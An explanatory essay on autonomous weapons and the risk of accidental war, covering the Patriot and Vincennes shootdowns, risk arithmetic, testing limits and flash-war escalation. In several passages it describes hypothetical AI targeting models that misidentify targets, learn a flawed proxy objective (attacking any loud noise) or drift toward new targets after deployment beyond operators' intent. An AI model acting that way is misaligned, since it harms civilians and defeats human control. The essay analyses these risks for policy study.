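# Autonomous weapons and accidental war: payload limits, transparency during development, and verification

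## What autonomous weapons are and what counts as accidental war

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries have used some of these weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise vehicles or people. Governments have debated rules for them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Anews reported that in 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years.

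Much of that debate concerns civilians and the laws of war. A separate worry is that an autonomous weapon could attack a rival state's forces by mistake, and that this could escalate into a war neither government chose. Two possible remedies are a payload cap, which limits the destructive power such a weapon may carry, and development transparency, which means that states disclose a weapon's autonomy, tests, limits and failures before they field it. How much either would help depends on which step between the malfunction and the war it affects, and on whether anyone could check compliance.

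### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) and explains how these weapons work. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and software compares the readings with a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of warship. A match triggers the attack, so the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

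An autonomous weapon does not need AI. Zachary Kallenborn's *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* (Brookings) gives the example of a pressure-triggered landmine that Confederate forces laid in the American Civil War. The ICRC also counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes them. The ICRC's definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked, as well as software that only advises a commander.

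Human control over an attack comes in degrees. With human approval, the weapon can engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous, and others speak of a human "in the loop". Under supervised autonomy, the weapon attacks on its own while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. In unsupervised operation, nobody can stop it, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the radio link or because the weapon never had one. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers both supervised and unsupervised operation.

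These distinctions blur in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm, meaning many uncrewed weapons that coordinate and act as one force, at a particular formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm now searches for individual tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether a human still selected the targets. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons as one of degree, since a sentry gun with an off switch still finds and shoots its targets faster than anyone can follow. According to Kallenborn, a person needs about 250 milliseconds to react to something seen, while one German system for protecting vehicles reacts to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in under one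 millisecond. A supervisor can shut such a system down between attacks but usually cannot veto a single shot.

Human control over a weapon also depends on the orders its operators follow. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop. The drone can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but its operators make the final call on each attack, according to Just Security. A military can reverse that choice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that US policy has never required a human in the loop, despite a widespread belief that it does. The revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always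 in the loop for critical decisions.

### Three weapons in service

The US Navy's Phalanx is a ship's gun that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles at close range, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets aimed at towns. In automatic mode, both select and fire at targets without waiting for human approval. They are among the least alarming autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use fire at objects such as missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, many are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. The Pentagon exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. To qualify, they must protect crewed bases or vessels against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and they must fire at objects, not people.

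The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use armed drone that waits over an area and dives into a target that it or its operator has found. When the Harpy's sensor detects an enemy radar, the drone homes in and destroys it without anyone approving that particular target. According to Just Security, the Harpy is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It entered service in about 1990, more than thirty years before the current debate about AI.

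Sources disagree about whether an operator can steer the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared over Ukraine in 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence claims that the drone uses AI to search for and select targets, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds that Russia reportedly sends it out in groups of two to about six. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judge in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Their main physical evidence is that Ukrainian technicians found no parts in intercepted V2Us that would have let an operator steer them. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*, which also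 relies on Ukrainian intelligence, describes a manual mode that runs over a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. The two accounts may describe different production batches.

Outside observers have been more guarded. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the drone's ability to find targets depends on how well Russia trained its models. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The missing control link is good evidence that nobody supervised those drones in flight, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a link could also fly to a target that someone had fixed before launch. CSIS therefore has to rely on observed behaviour to show that the drones chose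 their targets. People have argued similarly since 2021 about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya without any data link to an operator. Its manufacturer disputes that account. In both cases, the hardware is evidence of what the weapon could do, but not of which mode its users had switched on.

### Written rules and learned models

The Harpy follows a simple rule. It attacks the source of any signal that matches the stored profile of an enemy radar. This rule would also make it attack a friendly or civilian transmitter with a matching signal every time. But someone who knows the rule can work out many of these cases in advance and keep the weapon away from them.

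No such sentence exists for a weapon built on machine learning. Its developers feed a model large numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting problems. The model is brittle, so its performance can drop sharply in conditions that differ from its training data, even where a person would think the difference irrelevant. It is opaque, so a tester often cannot see why it classified a truck as a tank. It may also drift, getting worse after deployment without its operators noticing. In one of the paper's examples, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the model more closely to the test setting, and it underperforms in the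 tropics even though its training data included them. Kallenborn gives an everyday example in which a sticky note was enough to make an advanced vision system label an apple an iPod.

The older weapons are still dangerous. In a crowded place, a crude rule may err far more often than a good model would, and landmines are the obvious example. But people can foresee a crude rule's errors more easily than a learned model's. Errors in learned models are also likely to come in clusters, since every drone that runs the same model has the same blind spot.

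Simmons-Edler and colleagues base a definition on this difference, with two conditions that a military system must meet. First, machine learning must be necessary for the system to function and must bring risks specific to AI: misidentified targets, unpredictable escalation, drift after deployment, or degraded performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, at least one capability that needs machine learning must contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human oversees it. They define systems by behaviour rather than by labels because a loitering munition can switch between human approval and independent attack from one mission to the next, so a threshold such as "full autonomy" would miss most of what armies field.

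This definition covers a different set of systems from the ordinary one. It excludes the Harpy, because that weapon's tracking is simple and predictable. It includes the V2U, if the Ukrainian reports are right, and Project Maven, an American system that helps commanders with targeting but fires nothing itself. The two-part test is a better guide than the Pentagon's wording to where surprises will come from. For accidental war, though, it is too narrow in leaving out weapons that follow written rules, because a rival that loses a ship will hardly care whether a neural network or a written rule was responsible.

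### Accidental, inadvertent, unauthorised, deliberate

An accidental war begins through a malfunction, an unauthorised act or a misreading, without either government having decided on war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how an AI weapon on border patrol could classify warning shots as an attack and return fire. To extend their example, suppose that this fire kills a patrol from the neighbouring state, which takes the deaths for the start of an offensive and shells the border posts. If the first state believes the shelling was unprovoked and fires back, the classification error will have led to war.

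Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. It can happen even when every machine works as intended. Suppose a government orders underwater drones to follow a rival's submarines and considers this routine surveillance. The rival concludes that the drones are there to sink its nuclear deterrent, and destroys the drones.

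Unauthorised use is an attack that someone carries out without authority, such as a local commander launching loitering munitions across a border against standing orders. It is a way a war can start, not a separate kind of war. If it leads to fighting between the two states that neither government decided on, the war is accidental. A war is deliberate if a government decides to fight, even if the weapons it uses are entirely autonomous, as when a cabinet decides to seize an island and sends an autonomous swarm ahead to destroy the radars.

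An accidental war still contains deliberate acts. In the border example, the neighbour chose to shell because of a false belief about what had happened. The wreckage can also look the same in all four cases, and a government that attacked on purpose may claim a malfunction, just as one whose weapon did malfunction will. The victim therefore has to judge how far to believe the claim.

### From malfunction to war in three factors

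An unintended engagement is an attack on something the commander did not mean to have attacked. Its contribution to the risk of war is a product of three numbers:

$$W = N \times p \times q$$

*W* is the expected number of accidental wars per year, *N* the number of missions that autonomous weapons carry out near rival forces each year, *p* the chance of an unintended engagement per mission, and *q* the chance that such an engagement leads to war. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, sought to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. That aim roughly corresponds to reducing *p* and *q*, but it does not include reducing *N*.

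Nobody has measured these factors, so the numbers here are invented only to show the arithmetic. If there are 10,000 missions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unintended engagement, and each unintended engagement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war, there would be an average of one unintended engagement a year and one war every thousand years. Over thirty years at that rate, the chance of at least one such war would be about 3 per cent.

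The averages can mislead because the factors tend to rise together. In a crisis, the opposing forces are closer, they behave in ways the designers never tested, and both governments already expect an attack. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 missions take place in a crisis, with *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *q* at 1 in 20, and that the other 9,900 keep the old values. Unintended engagements barely increase, from 1 a year to 1.09. Expected wars rise from 0.001 to about 0.006 a year, and the 100 crisis missions account for more than four fifths of them. A long peacetime record with few mistakes would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of war.

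The product also excludes inadvertent escalation, where no engagement goes wrong. It treats each engagement as a separate event, though a shared software fault could produce twenty engagements in an hour, which would look much more deliberate than one. Very fast exchanges between automated systems on both sides, sometimes called flash war, would show up as a higher *q*.

A payload cap works mainly on *q*. A smaller warhead does nothing to help the software tell a fishing boat from a missile boat, so *p* stays where it was, but the mistake kills fewer people and leaves the other government more room to wait for an explanation. Transparency may work on both *p* and *q*. Developers who must disclose failed tests have a reason to find and repair the faults, and a rival who knows that a patrol weapon treats warning shots as an attack can avoid firing them. After an accident, earlier disclosure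 of the same fault would make the claim of malfunction easier to believe. Again with invented numbers:

| Case | Missions per year (*N*) | Unintended engagement per mission (*p*) | War per engagement (*q*) | Expected wars per year (*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Payload cap cuts *q* to a fifth | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.0002 |
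| Same cap, five times the missions | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.001 |
| Transparency halves *p* and *q* | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00025 |

The third row is included because a cap could lead militaries to replace a few large weapons with many small, cheap ones, and enough extra missions would cancel the gain. Transparency could also raise *p*, because an opponent who reads about a weapon's blind spots learns how to fool it.

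## How an autonomous weapon comes to attack the wrong target

The chance *p* that a mission ends in an unintended engagement depends on a few steps. The weapon senses an object, classifies it and applies a rule about when to attack. It may also exchange data with other units, and a human supervisor may have time to stop it. Each step can fail, and in the accidents that governments have investigated most closely, several failed within minutes of each other.

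### The Tornado shootdown, step by step

The Patriot is a US Army system of radars and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. An operator must authorise the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, identifies a fault at every step leading to the shootdown.

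The first fault was in sensing. The battery sent the jet an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which prompts an aircraft to send a coded reply, but received none. The jet's IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might have helped, but the battery did not have it loaded.

The Patriot's computer then misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. It compared the jet's flight path with a stored description that covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The description was so broad that a Tornado descending to land matched it. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile.

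The communications link could have corrected the error, but much of the battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning cut off from headquarters. Only the supervisors could still catch the error, and they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. FlightGlobal describes them as newly trained. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

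The inquiry concluded that a working IFF reply would have prevented the shot, and that more complete information about the airspace would have made it less likely. The software's error was serious, but it killed two people only because the usual ways of catching it were missing.

### The F-18 and the problem of trust

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, according to Hawley. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 with its own seeker, and killed the pilot.

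Automation contributed more here than in the Tornado case. The system reported a target that did not exist, the automatic mode turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and the seeker picked out the aircraft. The human error was that the officer did not know, or forgot under pressure, which mode the batteries were in.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but fitted the 2003 Iraq war poorly. Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere.

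The error rate depends on what the shootdowns are measured against. The US Army Research Laboratory puts the two shootdowns at 18 per cent of engagements, or two out of eleven. As a share of all the friendly aircraft the batteries could have observed, they are about one in a million. On a peacetime patrol near a rival's forces, there may be no legitimate targets at all, in which case every shot the weapon takes is a mistake.

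Hawley blames over-trust more than software. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was so pleased with the Patriot that it cut crews' training and experience and taught them rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills operators needed to follow everything else in the sky. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are bad at this kind of supervision. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

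### When the computer was right

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner was at about 12,950 feet and climbing when the ship fired its first missile, but several of the crew reported or remembered it descending, and some put it at about 7,800 feet.

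The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Early on, an operator picked up an IFF code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed his query at the airfield and the setting did not follow the airliner automatically. From then on, the crew treated the contact as an F-14. Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor reporting its altitude had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer advising the captain passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him, and testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

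The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the false altitude was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision to fire. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the military also used, it was heading straight for the ship, and it had not answered warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to act.

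Automation contributed little to the Vincennes crew's decision to fire, though poor design added to the confusion. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude in real time, and officers accepted a wrong altitude from a colleague. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had accepted a computer's wrong classification.

In a similar accident in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, faulted the captain's decision, the crew's preparation, and problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. There is much less public evidence about the loitering munitions now flying over Ukraine, because armies at war rarely publish inquiries into what their drones hit by mistake.

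The best-known accident with an automated gun may have been caused by a mechanical failure rather than by the gun's targeting. In October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005, a computer-aided anti-aircraft gun, swung out of its safe arc during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa and fired, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Journalists at first suspected the software, but military investigators reportedly traced the accident to a small pin that had sheared in the mechanism that turns the gun. Powered movement and a very high rate of fire still made the accident worse, because the burst was over before anyone could react.

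### Unfamiliar conditions, deception and bad objectives

None of these systems depended on a learned model, but weapons that do can fail in some of the same ways.

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target when it operates in conditions it wasn't designed or trained for. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and a false alarm would have been tolerable in a nuclear war. The Patriot used the same logic in lower airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Someone who knew where the logic came from could see the mismatch, as Hawley did. If a weapon uses an opaque learned model, people may not notice such a mismatch in advance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a targeting model trained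 on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

An enemy can also create misleading conditions on purpose. In the Kosovo war of 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks, and NATO pilots bombed some of them. Those dummies only wasted bombs, but an enemy who knows an autonomous weapon's target profile could make it attack the wrong target. A transmitter that imitated an air-defence radar might draw a radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy to a neutral ship. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists spoofing, hacking and jamming among the possible causes of failure. Jamming can also cut the link that would have let a supervisor notice the deception.

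Sometimes a weapon does exactly what its designers specified, but the specification is wrong. Like the Harpy, anti-radiation missiles can attack civilian transmitters. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who fire such missiles where civilian transmitters are operating. When a weapon's objective is learned, even a careful user may not foresee the problem. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which commanders want to reduce enemy activity and measure it by the sound of gunfire. The weapon learns to attack any source of loud noise, including fireworks and building sites.

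A weapon that keeps learning during combat could start choosing different targets after deployment. Colijn and Podar imagine one that learns to favour targets important to the enemy's supply lines and gradually moves on to bridges and power plants. Developers can prevent this by freezing the model before each mission, but a frozen model goes out of date as uniforms, vehicles and tactics change. Updating it between missions avoids both problems only if somebody tests each new version, and armies in combat have little time for testing.

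Both scenarios are hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than the inquiries. They show how a weapon could fail but don't establish that one has failed that way in war.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Their complexity means that small faults combine in ways nobody has anticipated, and operators cannot see what is happening. Tight coupling means that each part acts directly on the next with no slack, so the trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to have both properties.

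High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, run dangerous technology with very few accidents. People in these organisations expect failure and look for early signs of it. They train constantly, learn from small errors, let those closest to a problem respond to it, and use overlapping checks so that if one person or part fails, another can prevent an accident.

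High-reliability theorists think those overlapping checks make a system safer. Normal accident theorists reply that each one adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. The F-18 case supports the second view, since the standby order was an extra check. It gave the officer at headquarters a new control whose effect depended on a setting elsewhere, and although he was trying to be careful, his order caused the missile to fire.

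But the Patriot's history also supports the high-reliability view. Its main weaknesses were known before 2003. The Defense Science Board says that the encrypted IFF system had already performed badly in many exercises, and Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers of automatic operation. A more attentive organisation might have avoided both shootdowns. Hawley's own view is closer to Perrow's. The Army changed its procedures and training after the war, but he wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script.

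The high-reliability approach is harder to apply to autonomous weapons that first meet an adversary in war. A carrier crew launches aircraft every day and can learn from each near miss, but a military cannot test its weapons in advance against an enemy's real jamming and decoys, because the enemy keeps the best of them secret until they are needed and changes them once they have worked. A commander may also order radio silence to preserve surprise, as UNIDIR points out, which prevents anyone from monitoring the weapon's behaviour. Good organisation can lower *p* for faults people can discover in peacetime. But for the first days of a war, or for a crisis in which both sides deploy unfamiliar weapons, Perrow's pessimism is the better guide, even though his theory does not predict how often accidents will happen.

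### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, has stressed that a flaw in an autonomous weapon exists in every copy of it. People make mistakes too, but different people tend to make different ones. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

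Suppose a navy has 1,000 identical weapons and each one meets one ambiguous object a day. In the first case, each weapon independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly attacking the object it meets. In the second, all the weapons work perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day some condition, perhaps a new paint scheme on a rival's boats, makes them all attack.

| Outcome on a given day | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
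|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attack | about 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more wrong attacks | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Both columns have the same average, so a navy that looked only at average error rates would see no difference between them. But the shared flaw produces long periods with no wrong attacks and then 1,000 in one day.

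Real fleets fall between the two columns. Weapons in different places encounter different conditions, so a flaw rarely triggers in all of them at once. Human crews also share errors if they have had the same training, as the Patriot crews had. One correction to shared software can repair the whole fleet, but somebody has to notice the flaw first, and it can go unnoticed during a long period without accidents.

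### What testing can establish

Testing before deployment should catch such flaws, but it cannot easily show that a failure is very rare. If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

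$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A weapon that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail once in every 100 missions. To support the rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial failed. Ruling out a rate above one in a million, roughly the Patriot's rate per friendly aircraft, would take three million trials without a failure.

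Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Running 1,000 copies of the same model through the same scene is closer to one trial than to 1,000. If developers change the model after a failure, they have a new model, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again.

Tests can also miss a fault that appears only under conditions they leave out. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes the official audit, which attributed the failure to a software fault in the battery's weapons control computer. The tracking error grew the longer the computer ran, so any number of short tests could have missed it. This fault prevented an interception, but one that makes a weapon attack the wrong target could stay hidden in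 the same way.

Simulation can provide millions of trials, but only of situations that somebody thought to simulate. Google's self-driving cars had driven more than two million kilometres on real roads by 2016, and the company still wanted considerably more testing. UNIDIR doubted that anyone could arrange equivalent testing for weapons, which in real use face an enemy trying to defeat them. A perfect test record would therefore provide limited reassurance, even if a state disclosed it to a rival.

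### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Frightened or tired people also attack the wrong targets. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that AI could reduce such errors. It cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan, which found that target misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces. Human operators made most of those misidentifications.

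The figure shows that human error is a serious problem, but not that software would make fewer errors. People did most of the target identification in Afghanistan, so they would have made most of the mistakes even if they were more accurate than any machine. A fair test would compare the error rates of people and software judging the same scenes.

CNAS also suggests that better automated processing of data might have prevented the Vincennes disaster. The investigation partly supports this, since Aegis had the correct altitude and stressed crew members reported the wrong one. But this is evidence only for automation that informs a person. An automatic rule for firing might have counted the airfield, the course and the unanswered warnings against the airliner, as Admiral Crowe did.

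A better argument for uncrewed weapons as a way to prevent accidental war may be that they have no crew to protect. The captain of the Vincennes fired partly to protect his crew. A navy could program an uncrewed boat to hold its fire, and accept losing the boat if it failed to recognise an attacker. Navies might not accept that, particularly for expensive boats.

Military restraint has also kept some risky weapons out of use. According to CNAS, the Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended engagements, especially over larger areas and longer searches. The Navy did field CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened only for submarines. No civilian objects were nearby, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The good safety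 record that CNAS claims for American autonomous weapons therefore comes partly from their use in narrow settings, and it may not carry over to weapons that search wide areas.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* proposes a better comparison, between people using autonomous weapons and people using older ones in the same conditions. For the Patriot in 2003, that would mean asking how many friendly aircraft its crews would have shot down in semi-automatic mode, and how many missiles they would have let through. The crews who relied on automation shot down two friendly aircraft, but none of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged did any damage. Hawley criticizes the automatic mode, but he thinks intercepting ballistic missiles is too fast and complex for people to control each shot.

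## How one mistaken attack could grow into a war

Suppose an autonomous patrol boat has fired on a rival's boat by mistake. Most incidents like this would probably end in a diplomatic protest. The chance *q* that this one ends in war depends on what the rival's own weapons do in the next few minutes and what its government believes in the next few hours.

### Machines that react to each other

A flash war is a rapid escalation between automated systems that react to each other faster than people can intervene. The idea comes from the stock market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' report, which traces the crash to one large sale on a day when investors were already nervous about Greece. Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas, had set a program to sell 75,000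 E-Minis, futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As other firms' programs reacted, the volume rose, so Waddell & Reed's program sold faster.

The E-Mini fell 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, report a peak of 194 price changes in one second, compared with an average of about 1.5 in 2008. The exchange's computer then stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price steadied.

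Paul Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours he fears that within several decades, swarms of thousands of drones might fight along an entire front while their commanders watched like coaches on the sidelines. The commanders could change the general instructions but could not intervene in real time. Scharre thinks competition could push militaries to fight this way even if they dislike it, because a side that keeps people in the loop may lose to one whose machines decide faster, even if they decide badly.

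There are reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that forecasts keep placing war "at machine speed" ten years away, while real militaries have become more dependent on information systems and worse at coordinating them. Distance also slows escalation. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover ten kilometres, which is long enough for someone to make a phone call. A flash war therefore needs forces that are already close together, or weapons much faster than today's cheap drones.

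### How fast could an exchange grow?

Filimonov and Sornette analyse the market with a branching model, in which each price change can trigger further changes. The branching ratio is the average number of changes that each one triggers directly. A chain of reactions always dies out if the ratio is 1 or less, but may keep growing if it is above 1. They estimate that about 30 per cent of E-Mini price changes in 1998 were reactions to earlier price changes, and that the share has been over 70 per cent since 2007. In this model that share equals the branching ratio, so the ratio had moved much closer to 1.

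The same arithmetic works for weapons, although nobody has measured the ratio for them and the numbers below are invented. Let *r* be the average number of new engagements that each engagement triggers in the next round, counting both sides. After *n* rounds, the expected total, including the first mistake, is

$$E = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^n = \frac{r^{n+1}-1}{r-1}$$

If *r* is below 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − *r*), however long the exchange lasts. With *r* = 0.5, the average is 2 engagements, including the original mistake. Suppose instead that *r* = 1.2, each round takes 30 seconds, and people stop the exchange after 10 minutes. That leaves time for 20 rounds, and the total is about 225 engagements.

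| *r* | Length of a round | People stop it after | Expected engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 seconds | never | 2 |
| 0.9 | 30 seconds | never | 10 |
| 1.1 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 64 |
| 1.2 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 32 |
| 1.2 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 225 |
| 1.2 | 15 seconds | 10 minutes | about 8,800 |

The result depends most on whether *r* is above or below 1. If *r* is below 1, people's reaction time hardly matters, but if it is above 1, halving that time cuts the total from 225 to 32. *r* depends partly on how militaries configure their weapons. If a boat is only allowed to shoot down munitions coming at it, each engagement gives the other side little to react to. If it is also allowed to fire at the launcher and call on nearby boats to do the same, *r* could easily exceed 1.

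The weakest assumption is that *r* stays constant. Two patrols with 60 missiles between them cannot fight 225 engagements, let alone 8,800, unless the rest of their forces join in. But *r* might rise during the exchange if each attack puts more units on alert.

Chains also vary widely in length. If the number of further engagements that each engagement triggers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, about two thirds of chains end on their own, after an average of about six engagements. The remaining third average about 700 engagements. A navy could therefore see several small exchanges end on their own and wrongly conclude that its settings were safe.

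### Why battlefields have no circuit breaker

The five-second pause in 2010 was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too fast. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says that the E-Mini stopped falling when trading paused, while the stock market, which had no circuit breaker of this kind, kept falling. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but FOW also reports that prices stabilised after the pause. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks.

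Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes of stock exchanges. An exchange can pause trading because every order passes through its computers and traders must accept its rules to trade there. The pause applies to all traders at once, so nobody loses by stopping first. Two hostile navies have no shared computer or referee that could impose a pause. If one stops firing, it cannot be sure that the other will, and it may lose ships while it finds out. Unlike trades, which an exchange can cancel after a crash, sinkings cannot be undone.

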